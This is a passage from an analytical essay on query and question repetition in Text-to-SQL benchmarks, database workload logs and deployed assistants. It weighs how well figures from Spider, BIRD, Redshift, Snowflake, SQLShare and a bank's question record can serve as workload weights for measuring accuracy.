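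So the 71% is inflated as a measure of how well the model writes new queries, but it could be accurate for an office where 78% of questions recur. However, nobody had measured how often questions recur in a real office. GeoQuery's 78% reflects how its creators built the dataset and how researchers split it. The effect of construction is even clearer in Advising, where Finegan-Dollak and colleagues collected paraphrases of each question and then inserted random course names and instructors, so one question about who teaches a course next semester could become many.

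ATIS comes closest to an exception, because its questions came from people who were assigned the task of booking flights. One SQL pattern, with table and column names left blank, covers 870 of its 5,280 questions. This repetition may reflect what the participants needed, but it's hard to know how well their task matched the demands on a real booking desk.

Going back to the old question splits therefore wouldn't resolve the complaint. A test for the wholesaler needs a value of $m$ from the wholesaler's own records and separate scores for familiar and new templates. *TrustSQL* (2024) provides the separate scores. In the validation and test sets of its single-subject datasets, SQL structures that also appear in training outnumber new ones three to one. That ratio is a design choice, so it can't be used as $m$, but anyone who has a value of $m$ could apply it to the two scores.

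### How many questions repeat a template

Jivani and colleagues looked for repeated templates in the development sets of both benchmarks, masking only the constants. The first three rows of this table show their figures, and the last two are derived from them.

| | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,534 | 1,034 |
| Templates with more than one question | 61 | 482 |
| Questions that use those templates | 134 | 966 |
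| Questions with an earlier match | 73 (4.8%) | 484 (46.8%) |
| Different templates in total | 1,461 | 550 |

The fourth row is for a system that receives the questions one at a time and stores each template when it first appears. The first question on a template finds no match, and every later one does. That leaves 134 − 61 = 73 matched questions in BIRD and 966 − 482 = 484 in Spider, regardless of the order in which the questions arrive.

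The same paper gives two counts of BIRD templates, 61 in the text and 73 in an appendix table. If 73 templates cover the 134 questions, only 61 questions (4.0%) have an earlier match. On either count, a system that remembered every earlier question could reuse a template for about one BIRD question in twenty.

For Spider the figure is nearly one in two, which looks much more like a workload in which people keep asking the same things. But the 966 questions are spread almost evenly over the 482 templates. Two questions per template would make 964, just two short of the total, so at least 480 templates must have exactly two questions each, and none can have more than four.

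The most common template in Spider's development set accounts for at most 0.4% of questions. That share would be larger in a workload where some questions are more popular than others, as at the wholesaler, where half of all questions use the regional sales template.

### Spider's pairs are mostly paraphrases

The pairs probably come from the review step, in which Spider's annotators added a second wording to some questions. In the public data on Hugging Face, a training database about farms has "How many farms are there?" followed by "Count the number of farms," both with the same SQL. The next 12 queries in that database also come in pairs, with the same constants each time. The preceding database, about government departments, has 16 questions with 16 different queries. The development set on Hugging Face also has pairs, such as "How many singers do we have?" and "What is the total number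 of singers?" for the same count.

The totals for Spider as a whole also suggest that few repeated queries differ only in their constants, such as "South" instead of "North". Of its 10,181 questions, 4,488 (44%) repeat a query already in the benchmark. In the development set, 47% repeat a template. If many repeats had the same template but different constants, the gap between these two figures would probably be larger. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers the full benchmark and the second only part of it.

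BIRD had no such paraphrasing step, and its repeat rate is 5%, compared with 47% for Spider. This difference comes largely from one instruction to Spider's annotators, so it is very weak evidence about users.

Comparing the text of questions also gives the wrong measure of repetition. Ashsinha1 found 77 groups of near-identical questions in Spider's training set, but only 8 were real duplicates. For example, "How many players are there?" appears once for a tennis database and once for a riding club. Comparing wording can also easily miss paraphrased questions, which have the same SQL.

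Spider's question pairs show whether a system gives the same answer when someone rewords a question. They are less useful for testing whether it can reuse last month's query with this month's date, because the constants don't change within a pair. In the standard test, a system also answers each question from scratch, so answering the first doesn't help it with the second.

The pairs also make Spider scores less precise than the number of questions suggests. Suppose a system scores 90% on the development set. The standard error would be 0.9 points if the 1,034 questions were independent, but 1.3 points if the system always got both questions in a pair right or both wrong. The actual figure is probably somewhere in between, because models sometimes answer one wording correctly and the other incorrectly.

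Counting each template once, instead of each question once, can't do much to correct for missing frequencies. It would raise the weight of the 68 unpaired questions from 6.6% to 12.4%. A system that failed all 68 and got everything else right would score only about 6 points lower as a result. For a system that was 10 points worse on the unpaired questions than on the rest, the drop would be about 0.6 points.

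### Counting SQL shapes across benchmarks

A much larger count seems to show far more repetition. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) collected 20,489 questions with SQL for 376 databases. They sorted the queries into templates to find out whether people need a language model to write SQL or whether a limited set of templates would be enough.

They used two definitions, both looser than Jivani and colleagues' because they blank out table and column names. A "hard" template keeps track of which blank is a table, which is a column and which table each column belongs to. A "soft" template replaces every table and column name with the same word. In soft form, the sales manager's query adds up an unnamed column from two joined, unnamed tables and has two filters, each comparing a column with a piece of text. The hospital's question about nurses on Ward 4 could fit the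 same template. Swapping the order of the manager's two filters would change the query's hard template, because the columns belong to different tables, but not its soft one.

This is how many templates it takes to cover a given share of the queries, starting with the most common:

| Share of queries | Hard templates | Soft templates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 7 |
| 30% | 58 | 42 |
| 50% | 306 | 140 |
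| 70% | 1,616 | 605 |
| 90% | 4,677 | 2,565 |
| 100% | 6,699 | 4,587 |

The 605 soft templates that cover 70% of the queries are 13% of all soft templates. Covering 90% of the queries takes 56% of the templates. The paper's introduction mistakenly says that 13% of templates cover 90% of queries, but the abstract, results section and detailed counts all give 70%.

The correction weakens the case for replacing language models. It takes 605 templates to cover 70% of queries, which is short of the vast majority that Li, Mimno and Jo say a few hundred templates cover. Reaching 90% takes another 1,960 templates, each covering only about two queries. Just over half of the soft templates occur only once. Even when a soft template fits, a system still has to choose the right tables and columns, which is a large part of text-to-SQL.

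Li, Mimno and Jo describe the distribution of template frequencies only as "power-law-like". When they plotted each template's frequency against its rank on logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly along a straight line. A power law, in which frequency falls in proportion to some fixed power of the rank, produces a straight line on such a plot, but a formal test of fit rejected the power law with a p-value close to zero.

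The seven most common soft templates cover about 10% of the queries, whereas the fitted line implies that the top two would be enough. Using the line to estimate how much of a workload a handful of templates could handle would therefore give too high a figure, even for this collection.

### Whose frequencies these are

If the 20,489 queries arrived one at a time, 67% would match an earlier hard template and 78% an earlier soft one. For strict templates, the figures were 5% in BIRD's development set and 47% in Spider's. The collections differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the increase must come from blanking out the names.

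Some of this repetition comes from Spider's paraphrases. Spider supplies 11,245 of the 20,489 queries, but the published benchmark has only 5,693 distinct queries, so Spider's share almost certainly includes queries repeated for paraphrased questions. If 44% of the 11,245 are exact repeats, as in the published benchmark, that makes about 4,950 repeats, or more than a third of all the matches to hard templates.

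Spider's checklist probably adds more repetition, because the students had to use the same list of SQL features in every database. Once table and column names are removed, a grouped count of flights and a grouped count of television episodes are the same template, and the students had to write something like it for each of the 200 databases.

Simple queries also share templates more often. Soft templates that occur at least 100 times use 1.4 tables on average, while those that occur once use 2.1. Li, Mimno and Jo interpret this as evidence that simple templates are useful in more situations. That may be true, but there are also fewer ways to write a query with one table and one filter than a query with three tables and a nested condition, so simple queries would match more often even if nobody preferred them. The result is therefore weak evidence that common questions in an office are easy.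 If they are, a benchmark would understate the accuracy users get.

Another 6,601 of the queries come from BIRD's training set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the rest. It produced 2,112 questions with SQL, at three levels of difficulty, for 88 database designs from a public website. The average is exactly 24 per database, which looks like a quota. Li, Mimno and Jo checked the questions and SQL by hand for correctness, but nobody had asked these questions in the course of work.

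Their frequencies therefore measure how often benchmark writers and a language model produced each SQL shape, so they can't supply the weights $p_t$ for a workload. They do suggest that people trying to write varied queries still reuse a fairly small set of constructions, and office workers with routine needs probably wouldn't vary theirs more.

The counts could also miss some repetition because, as Li, Mimno and Jo point out, two queries can return the same answer and still look completely different. For example, the manager's join and a nested query for the same total would count as separate templates.

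## Repetition in the logs of deployed databases

Companies that run databases for their customers have logs showing how often each query runs, which Spider and BIRD lack. Most published figures from these logs show far more repetition than BIRD's 5%, but much of it comes from software rather than people asking questions.

### Amazon Redshift

Amazon Redshift is a data warehouse, a database that companies rent to store and analyze business data. Customers run it on clusters, or groups of machines. *Why TPC Is Not Enough* (van Renen, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reports that in half of the clusters, 80% of queries are exact repeats.

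The researchers, most of them at Amazon, couldn't read customers' queries, so they worked from hashes, which are codes computed from a query's text. Identical texts produce the same hash, but nobody can recover the text from it. Before hashing, software removed comments and extra spaces, and for templates it also removed the constants. The repeat rate is the share of queries that are repeats. If a cluster runs eight queries and only five are distinct, the other three are repeats and the rate is 37.5%. At a rate of 80%, each distinct query runs five times on average.

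Van Renen and colleagues plot the rate at which templates repeat but don't state a figure. It must be at least as high as the rate for exact repeats, because identical queries share a template. They put the rate at which filters repeat at around 50% on about 60% of clusters. That is oddly low, since an exact repeat also repeats its filters. Statements with no filter, such as those that load data, may explain part of the difference.

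A repeat rate isn't enough to calculate the shares $p_t$ used in frequency-weighted accuracy. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 queries, 200 of them distinct. If each distinct query runs five times, each accounts for 0.5% of the workload. If 199 run once and one runs 801 times, that one accounts for about 80%. The repeat rate is 80% in both cases, but only in the second could a single query largely determine the accuracy users get.

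*Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) covers 30 days of database use by more than 35,000 applications at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It groups queries into "join templates" based on which tables they combine, a looser grouping than SQL templates. In about 60% of workloads, the most common join template occurred more than ten times as often as the least common, and in 20% more than a thousand times as often. In an average week, about 18% of a workload's join templates had not appeared the week before, though some of those could be from recurring monthly reports.

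Redshift customers also use few combinations of tables. In ten randomly chosen clusters, van Renen and colleagues found an average of 23.5 distinct combinations among more than 50,000 queries. A Text-to-SQL system given a list of the combinations people use would have far fewer to choose from than the schema allows.

The run times have a very long tail:

| Run time | Share of queries | Share of total run time |
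|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 seconds | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 to 1 second | 24.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 second to 1 minute | 12.1% | 20.6% |
| 1 to 10 minutes | 0.86% | 35.7% |
| Over 10 minutes | 0.09% | 41.1% |

The median query takes 0.1 seconds, but one in a thousand takes 203 seconds or more. Queries that finish within a tenth of a second make up most of the workload by count but almost none of it by machine time, so how common they are depends on the measure. An engineer trying to cut the computing bill would weight queries by run time, but someone estimating how often users get a right answer should count each request equally.

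### Snowflake's business intelligence queries

Snowflake is another rented data warehouse. In *Workload Insights From The Snowflake Data Cloud*, Szlang, Bress and colleagues (2025) analyzed 667 million queries from one region over seven days in October 2024 (their abstract says two weeks). They left out data-loading jobs and kept only queries from the most popular business intelligence tools, which turn a user's clicks into SQL and display the results as charts and reports.

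Szlang and colleagues could examine the SQL itself, and they compared it with TPC-DS, a standard set of queries for testing the speed of analytical databases.

| | Snowflake | TPC-DS |
|---|---|---|
| Outer joins, as a share of joins | 37% | 3% |
| Join keys that are text | 46% | 17% |
| Filtered columns that are text | 58% | 22% |
| Queries with filters nested more than two levels deep | 65% | 16% |

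An outer join keeps rows that have no match in the other table. If the wholesaler wants a list of all customers with their March spending, an outer join includes those who ordered nothing, while an ordinary inner join drops them. Among Snowflake queries with at least one join, about one in 200 had more than a hundred joins.

TPC-DS also has no metadata queries, which look up what tables or columns exist. On Snowflake, such commands made up 31% of all statements. These gaps don't necessarily apply to Spider and BIRD, which test whether a model can write SQL rather than how fast a database runs it.

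Some of the patterns reflect the tools more than their users. Many queries set a limit of 1,000,001 rows, the default in one popular tool. Of the queries that sort their results and set a limit, 60% set it to zero, which returns no data but shows the columns. Tools probably generate these queries, since a user looking for data would have little reason to request zero rows.

Szlang and colleagues give no repeat rate, but they say they kept duplicates because the findings were "nearly identical" without them. Keeping duplicates weights each query by how often it ran, while removing them counts each distinct query once. If both approaches give almost the same mix of joins, filters and nesting, then frequently run queries can't have been much simpler or more complex than the rest, at least by these measures.

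A Text-to-SQL system whose accuracy depended only on those features would score about the same with or without the weights. But the result covers all customers pooled, so frequency could still matter a lot within one company. It also leaves out other causes of error, such as company shorthand.

### Scientists who wrote their own SQL

SQLShare was a website where researchers uploaded their data and analyzed it by writing SQL. *Learning from SQL* (Jain, 2019) describes its log, which covers 591 users over about four years. Of the 25,052 queries, 24,096 (96%) were distinct, so only about 4% exactly repeated an earlier query.

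To count templates, Jain took each query's execution plan, the list of steps the database would follow to run it, and removed the constants. This is close to the strict definition of a template, except that it also groups queries that are written differently but run the same way. SQLShare had 15,199 templates, and 39% of its queries repeated the template of an earlier query, compared with 5% in BIRD and 47% in Spider.

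Jain compares SQLShare with the log of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a public database of stars and galaxies. Scientists use both systems, for tasks that Jain considers fairly similar.

| | SQLShare | Sky survey |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 25,052 | 7 million |
| Distinct queries | 24,096 | about 200,000 |
| Exact repeats | 4% | 97% |
| Distinct templates | 15,199 | 686 |

Users didn't write most of the survey's queries themselves. Applications generated many of them, including a Google Earth plugin and a point-and-click form on the survey's website, and users often ran the site's sample queries. The difference between the two groups of scientists' repeat rates, 4% and 97%, is therefore largely due to how they submitted queries.

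The survey's tables were fixed, while SQLShare's users kept uploading new ones and queried about a third of them only once. When data arrived in batches, some users copied an old query and changed only the table name. Under the strict definition, each copy is a new template, although the user is repeating a task. SQLShare also stored a preview of each saved query's results, so users could look at the preview again without rerunning the query. The copied queries and stored previews both make the log look less repetitive than the users' work was.

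The wholesaler's tables rarely change, like the sky survey's, but people would type their own questions to its assistant, as SQLShare's users typed their own SQL. Its templates would probably recur more often than SQLShare's 39%, because nobody uploads new tables every week, but we can't tell from either log how much more often.

### Repeated SQL without repeated questions

Suppose the wholesaler has a dashboard with six charts, and each chart sends the same query every five minutes for ten hours, making 720 queries a day. On the dashboard's first day, the staff also ask 100 questions, all different. The log for that day contains 820 queries, and 714 of them (87%) are exact repeats, all sent by the dashboard.

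Redshift's log probably contains many queries that software reruns automatically. Van Renen and colleagues list live dashboards and machine-generated SQL among the main trends they see. For more than half of the repeating queries, the median time between runs is just under 100 seconds. A timer is a more likely explanation for such short gaps than a person retyping a question, although a few people opening the same report could also produce them. Queries that run for more than an hour almost always repeat as well, and van Renen and colleagues suspect they are regular data-processing or analysis tasks.

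Less than half of Redshift's statements are `SELECT` queries, which answer questions. Most of the others load, change or delete data, or maintain the system. The repetition remains when these are excluded. *Redbench* (Wehrstein, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) examines one Redshift cluster, chosen partly because its level of repetition was typical. Of the cluster's 25,000 `SELECT` queries in May 2024, 73% repeated an earlier query and 87% read the same set of tables as an earlier one.

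Business intelligence tools also send queries that their users never see. For *Get Real*, Vogelsgesang, Haubenschild and colleagues (2018) collected over a million queries that the charting tool Tableau generated for about 62,000 public workbooks. Three quarters of them retrieved metadata or values such as the server's current time. The researchers note that their collection method inflated this share because it did not benefit from a cache that would answer many such requests in normal use.

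Dashboards could even reduce repetition in the questions an assistant receives. If many people at the wholesaler need the same figure every morning, somebody will probably build a dashboard for it, and they'll stop asking the assistant. The database log then contains many repeats of the dashboard's query, while the assistant receives the questions that no dashboard answers. A company that used the database log to set its $p_t$ would give most weight to questions its assistant hardly ever gets.

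### Traces without the SQL

Researchers outside these companies have even less data. With their study, van Renen and colleagues published Redset, a trace of three months of queries from 200 ordinary and 200 serverless Redshift clusters. It gives each query's timing, the tables it used and how many joins it had, but not its SQL. Snowflake released a similar trace of about 69 million queries from 2018. Szlang and colleagues published no trace because constants, table names and even a query's shape could reveal who the customer is.

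Counting repeats in a public trace involves some guesswork when the query text is missing. *Redbench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark by Wehrstein and colleagues, treats two Redset queries as the same if they read the same tables, have equal numbers of joins and table scans, and share a fingerprint used as a proxy for similarity. Wehrstein and colleagues describe the code they match as a fingerprint of the SQL text. If it ignores constants, some of the 73% are template matches rather than exact repeats.

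*Realistic Performance-Aware Query Generation* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to generate SQL queries that take about as much processor time and read about as much data as the originals. These queries are useful for testing a database under a realistic load, but they can't show what the customer asked.

*Cloud Analytics Benchmarking* (Georgoulakis Misegiannis, Steinert et al., 2026) gives an example of two queries with nearly identical measurements, although one joins two tables and the other joins five and groups the results differently. The paper also reports a test of a matching program on the measurements from 22 known queries. For four of them, the program picked a structurally different query even though the correct one was among the candidates. In one case it replaced an eight-table join with a two-table join.

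For a Text-to-SQL test, such a substitution would greatly change the difficulty. A model might write the two-table query correctly and fail on the other. The public traces therefore can't supply test questions, and they indicate only roughly how hard the common queries are. SQLShare is an exception because its queries are public, so researchers can use them to reweight a benchmark.

### Survivorship bias

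Even a complete log with all its SQL would leave out queries that people had given up on, like the wholesaler's refund questions. Marcus, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads* that when a database query is too slow, users rewrite it, find the answer elsewhere or do without. Heavy repetition in a log might therefore reflect which queries the database can run quickly enough, as well as what its users need.

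A new query often takes longer to start because the database has to compile it first. Redshift keeps compiled queries, so a repeated query can skip this step. If the delay discourages people from running new queries, systems with longer delays should have more repetitive workloads.

Marcus and colleagues compared eight database vendors, which they couldn't name. The typical share of queries that repeated within a week ranged from 58% to 75% across the vendors and was higher where start-up took longer. Start-up time accounted for 64% of this variation ($R^2$ = 0.643, $p$ = 0.017).

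The $R^2$ corresponds to a correlation of 0.80, but with only eight data points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. The data suggest that the relationship exists, but it could be weak or very strong.

Marcus and colleagues acknowledge that they used vendors whose data they could get, not a random sample. They took the figures from published research, vendors' reports, private correspondence and their own tests, so the figures may not be fully comparable. Vendors also have a financial interest in making their products look good. The cause could also be that different customers choose different databases. For example, a company that mostly runs scheduled reports may not mind a slow start and choose its database accordingly.

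Their other case follows a single system over time, which avoids some of these problems. In the 2010s, a summer intern at a database vendor sped up rollup queries, which calculate totals at several levels at once, such as by year, by month and by day. About 2% of users ran such queries before the change, and the share rose to about 6% in the 16 weeks after it. An engineer who had looked only at the log before the change would have seen little demand for rollups and probably worked on something else.

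The rise doesn't prove that slowness had been holding people back, since users may have discovered rollups by reading the release notes, as Marcus and colleagues point out. The example also covers only one feature of one product, chosen because the data were available. Still, it shows that a query's share of the log can triple within months of a system change, so treating that share as a fixed measure of need is risky.

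The finding that many queries repeat looks more robust, since even the systems with almost no start-up cost had fairly high repeat rates, and the lowest rate among the eight systems was 58%. Marcus and colleagues conclude that it is safe to expect many repeated queries in analytical workloads, but that whether they form a small or large majority depends partly on the system. New queries make up 42% of the total at the lowest repeat rate and 25% at the highest. That difference could matter a great deal for a Text-to-SQL system that does well on repeated queries and badly on new ones.

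A Text-to-SQL assistant could change the workload in this way. Before the wholesaler installs one, a sales manager can get routine figures from a dashboard but has to find an analyst and wait for the answer to an unusual question, a far longer delay than a few seconds of compiling. Once the manager can type the question, unusual requests become much easier, and their share may grow. None of these studies measured that effect, but it is a reason to expect the assistant's workload to be less repetitive than the old log.

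### What a log can represent

Marcus and colleagues call a workload the result of a "negotiation" between users and the system, but they still recommend studying logs because what people run is strongly related to what they want. A database log is good evidence of the work one system did for its users and their software during a particular period, so it is suitable for testing whether a faster cache or a bigger machine would help. It is much weaker evidence of how often people would ask an assistant each question.

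A company with its own log can narrow the gap. The wholesaler could discard metadata queries, data loading and scheduled queries, then count how often each template appears in the SQL that people wrote by hand. Each template's share of those queries would describe the analysts' work fairly well. But the sales manager can't write SQL, so the manager's questions appear in the log only if an analyst took them on, and then under the analyst's name and as the analyst interpreted them.

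The wholesaler would need a record of the manager's questions to study the manager's share of the workload. Such records are rarer than query logs, but Jivani and colleagues obtained one from a bank whose executives send their questions to database administrators.

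## What is known about the questions users ask

The bank executives' questions are the closest published match to what a Text-to-SQL assistant would receive. The executives write in ordinary language to the administrators of the bank's main data warehouse, mostly to request analysis and reports. A person asked every question, so dashboards can't inflate the number of repeats. Jivani and colleagues report that an administrator inspects the SQL for each question, so a system that stored old questions would also have a verified query for each one.

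### How often the bank's questions repeat a template

Jivani and colleagues grouped the questions by template and counted how many were in each group. Templates with a single question account for 30% of the workload, and templates with two account for about 22%. The researchers estimate that if the questions arrived one at a time, more than 50% would match an earlier one.

To check this, let $f_k$ be the share of questions that belong to templates with exactly $k$ questions. As in the counts for Spider and BIRD, all but the first of those $k$ questions match. The share of all questions with an earlier match is therefore

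$$m = \sum_{k} f_k\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Of every 100 questions in the bank, 30 use a template that appears only once, so they never match. Another 22 come in pairs that share a template, and one question in each pair matches, which gives 11 matches. The other 48 use templates with three or more questions. If each of those templates had exactly three, there would be 16 templates and 32 matches, for a total of 43. If a few heavily used templates covered all 48, nearly all of them would match and the total would approach 59. The two published figures alone therefore imply a match rate between 43% and 59%.

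The rate exceeds 50% only if the 48 questions share fewer than nine templates, an average of more than about 5.3 questions per template. (This is also the harmonic mean of template size, taken over questions.) Such an average seems plausible for a large bank, but some templates would have to be heavily used. For example, if templates with three questions made up another 15% of the workload, the larger templates would have to average more than eight questions each.

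The exact rate matters less than it might seem. The last column of the table below applies each rate to system C, the invented system that gets 60% of questions right on new templates and 90% on familiar ones.

| Average size of the bank's larger templates | Questions with an earlier match | Accuracy of system C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 questions | 43% | 72.9% |
| 5.3 questions | 50% | 75.0% |
| 10 questions | 54% | 76.3% |
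| Very large | 59% | 77.7% |

C would score 61.4% at the match rate in BIRD's development set, which is about 5%. Even at the lowest match rate consistent with the bank's figures, it would score more than 11 percentage points higher.

Spider's match rate of 47% falls within the bank's range, but almost all of Spider's matches come from pairs of questions. At the bank, pairs contribute only 11 percentage points, and the rest comes from templates shared by three or more questions. The bank's workload is less concentrated than the wholesaler's, where one template accounts for half of all questions. No template at the bank can account for more than 48% of questions, and more than half of the questions use templates that occur once or twice.

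These match rates are averages over the whole record, including the start, when the store is empty. A system that began with the full record would have a higher match rate. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next question needs a new template is roughly the share of questions so far whose template has appeared only once. For the bank that share is 30%, so about 70% of the next questions would match a stored template. The estimate assumes that questions keep arriving from the same mix. If an executive asks about one region after another in a single afternoon and then loses interest, the template looks common in the record but may be no use next month.

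### What the bank's figures leave open

Jivani and colleagues don't say how many questions the bank's record contains, what period it covers, or how they grouped the questions. Without the total, readers can't convert a template's size into its share $p_t$ of the workload. Ten questions would be 5% of a record of 200 but 0.1% of a record of 10,000. The period matters because a question asked monthly can't repeat in a three-week record.

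The grouping could raise or lower the match rate. If one administrator uses a join and another uses a nested query to answer the same kind of question, strict grouping counts their queries as two templates. But an administrator who reuses saved queries and edits the dates will produce more matching SQL than a model that writes each query from scratch.

The executives also had to ask another person and wait, so the record may lack small questions that they would put to an assistant.

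The workload doesn't include accuracy for individual templates, so it can't show whether a system would answer the bank's common questions more accurately than its rare ones.

### Questions from people who haven't seen the schema

The bank's record is private, so outsiders can't use it to study how executives phrase their questions. Dörschner and colleagues looked more closely at wording in a study of 80 students taking an information management course. Each student read a short description of a company's staff database or a database of scientific publications, but didn't see the tables or columns.

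The students then received problems to solve, such as identifying employees who might be about to leave because they were unhappy, or choosing an author for a newcomer award. They could enter up to ten questions per problem and most often entered two. The study produced 887 questions, all in German.

Dörschner and colleagues sorted the questions by whether they could translate them into SQL:

| | Questions | Share |
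|---|---|---|
| One clear translation | 321 | 36% |
| Several possible translations | 434 | 49% |
| No possible translation | 132 | 15% |

The most common reason a question had no translation was that it asked for something the database didn't contain. These questions made up roughly a tenth of the total. For example, one student asked which author had the best average reader rating, but the database had no ratings.

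The 36% figure is strict because Dörschner and colleagues counted even "Which publications were released in 2025?" as ambiguous, since it doesn't specify whether to return titles, journals or both. Most people would be content with a list of titles. Other questions mentioned "my keywords", which can't be identified from a questionnaire but might be available to a company's assistant. About 85% of the questions had at least one reasonable SQL translation, so an assistant that made sensible guesses or asked for clarification could answer many more than a third.

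Some questions are short and easy to read but still ambiguous. The SQL for "Which departments have the least diversity? Name 5." depends entirely on what the user means by diversity. A model that picks a definition without telling the user could answer a different question from the one the user meant.

Learning SQL did not make students' questions clearer. About 64 students took part before their database lectures, and a second round followed four weeks later. The share of questions with one clear translation into SQL was 36.5% in the first round and 35.6% in the second. People who know how a database works apparently still leave out details when thinking about a problem.

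### How benchmark questions differ

The students' questions averaged 9.7 words, while Dörschner and colleagues cite averages well above ten for Spider and BIRD. They found grammatical or spelling mistakes in 17.5% of the students' questions, even after ignoring punctuation and most capitalization errors. Mistakes are also common in FootballDB, a test set built from questions that real users asked about football.

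Spider's question writers had instructions to avoid vague questions, and native speakers corrected the English. Removing awkward questions later has a similar effect. For *KaggleDBQA* (2021), a benchmark built on databases from Kaggle, 20 people who didn't need to know SQL wrote 400 questions. *KaggleDBQA* kept 272 of them, leaving out the rest because they were yes/no, percentage or time-related questions, or because SQL couldn't express them. "Did sales rise last month?" is an ordinary question for a sales manager, but it could be excluded as both a yes/no and a time-related question.

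The study's setting also influenced how the students worded their questions. The database description used "Führungskraft", a formal German word for a manager, and the students used the same word in 85% of their references to managers. Dörschner and colleagues point out that other words are more common in everyday speech. Office workers would probably use their company's own vocabulary, which may differ from both the schema and any description a researcher writes.

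This study can't show how often people ask each question, because the researchers chose the problems and had between 48 and 55 students work on each one. If 30 students had asked which department pays best, that would show that the problem brings the question to mind, not that anyone at a company needs the figure 30 times a month. Choosing a job or an award winner is also a one-off decision, and no student had to produce the same report again the following week. The students' questions are useful for testing how a system handles vague wording, but their counts can't serve as $p_t$.

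### Repetition rates from deployed assistants

No operator of a deployed Text-to-SQL assistant appears to have published how often its users' questions repeat a template. The closest figures come from companies studying whether caching would save time, but those companies measured other kinds of repetition.

The most informative data come from PMG, a marketing company whose assistant builds dashboards from written requests. In *SemanticALLI*, Chillara, Kline and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 real requests by time and checked whether each of the last 500 resembled an earlier one. None was an exact repeat. If those 500 are typical, the true rate of exact repeats is probably below about 0.6%. In the Redshift cluster described earlier, 73% of `SELECT` queries repeated an earlier one. Both figures could be true of the same company, because software resends identical SQL while people seldom type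 the same sentence twice.

Chillara and colleagues also measured similarity in meaning by using a model to turn each request into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. By this measure, 38.7% of the later requests were close to an earlier one. This isn't a template match rate, and it could overcount or undercount repeated requests. "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" score about 0.96, well above the 0.90 threshold, but they refer to different revenue measures and need different columns. A long request for an executive summary of media figures and "Show media KPIs" might score below the threshold even if both people want the same dashboard.

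A much higher figure in the same study, 83.1%, is the share of the software assistant's chart-building steps that exactly repeated earlier ones. The assistant broke the 500 requests into 4,841 steps, nearly ten per request, and 4,023 were repeats. Standard charts that appear on many dashboards would produce this result even if every user wanted something slightly different.

PayPal's assistant, COGNI, answers questions from both a data warehouse and a collection of slide decks. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) mention in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* that its cache answers 35–40% of questions in production. The cache reuses an answer only if the new question passes several checks, including that it concerns the same measure, region and period. A cache hit therefore means that the new question nearly repeats an earlier one, with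 the same constants but possibly different wording.

If PayPal's figure of 35–40% is right, the share of its questions that match an earlier template should be higher still, because a question about Germany can reuse the template of one about France but not its answer. The cache also misses some repeats, and in a test it recognized 47 of 54 rewordings. But Rathore and colleagues mention the figure only in passing, to project how much time caching would save. They don't say what period or how many questions it covers, and they don't separate database questions from those about slides.

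Other operators don't give a repetition rate. *RedParrot* (2026) reports only that repetition is high among users' questions at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes a LinkedIn chatbot with more than 300 users a week. Its most popular uses are fixing SQL queries, writing them and finding data. Spider and BIRD don't contain requests to fix a broken query. Only about 20% of each week's users return the following week, which suggests that most people don't use the chatbot to get a regular weekly figure.

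*RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (Bin Vedat, Yarkan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,847 questions from 47 users of a personnel database over six months. The paper attributes 41% of failed queries to vague wording, such as "Show me the engineers". Users also changed their questions after training, which raised success rates by about 15%. The log could have supplied a repeat rate, but the paper's totals don't agree. The paper also gives an average of 150 questions a day, which would make about 27,000 in six months, and a results table lists only 347. Any repeat rate based on these totals would need to state clearly which questions it covered.

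General chatbots have much lower repetition rates, but they make a poor comparison. *InstCache* (2024) puts repetition at 3.6% in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. *SCALM* (2024) reports that a small cache could answer 3.8% and 6.4% of requests in two other collections. It sampled 1,000 conversations from each, which understates repetition because a repeat is counted only if the sample includes both requests. Chatbot users also don't share a database, whereas everyone at the wholesaler asks about the same customers and orders.

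### Public records of what people asked

A few public collections contain requests that people made for their own purposes, but they too have gaps. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021) uses queries from a website where anyone can explore data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Users wrote the SQL themselves and could save it with a title. After cleaning, the collection has 12,023 examples. A title may differ from how the user would phrase the question to an assistant, and a saved query doesn't show how often anyone needs the answer.

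The evidence on difficulty is slightly better. *Optimally Summarizing Data by Small Fact Sets for Concise Answers* (2021) describes a public voice assistant for questions about flights, software developers and American primary elections, which received about 1,500 different spoken requests. The researchers examined the last 50 for each subject and found none that needed complex SQL, such as a condition on a group of rows. Spider's writers, by contrast, had to include nested queries for every database.

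However, the 150 requests included calls for help and requests to repeat the last answer. The assistant also couldn't answer some data questions, such as those that required finding a maximum value or comparing two groups, so its users may have learned to ask simple ones. The count of different requests also doesn't show how often each was repeated.

The most complete public record, and one of the oldest, is in *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* (Damerau, 1981). It lists all 788 questions that the planning department of White Plains, New York, asked in 1978, when IBM let the department question a database of about 10,000 plots of land in English. They include "Where are the churches on North Street?" and "What properties does Longo own?" A researcher could still write the SQL for each question and count the templates, which isn't possible with the bank's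 or PayPal's records.

The system completed only 513 of the questions, and users sometimes tried several times before telephoning a developer for help. Counting each attempt would make a single request that kept failing look like repeated demand for a template. One member of staff also asked most of the questions, so the record largely reflects that person's work.

The department's workload also changed quickly, from 180 questions in March to only 8 in December. Damerau attributes the decline to a new planning director, who gave the department different work. Template shares from March would have been a poor guide to what the planners needed by the end of the year.

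## Experiments that add repeated queries to Spider and BIRD

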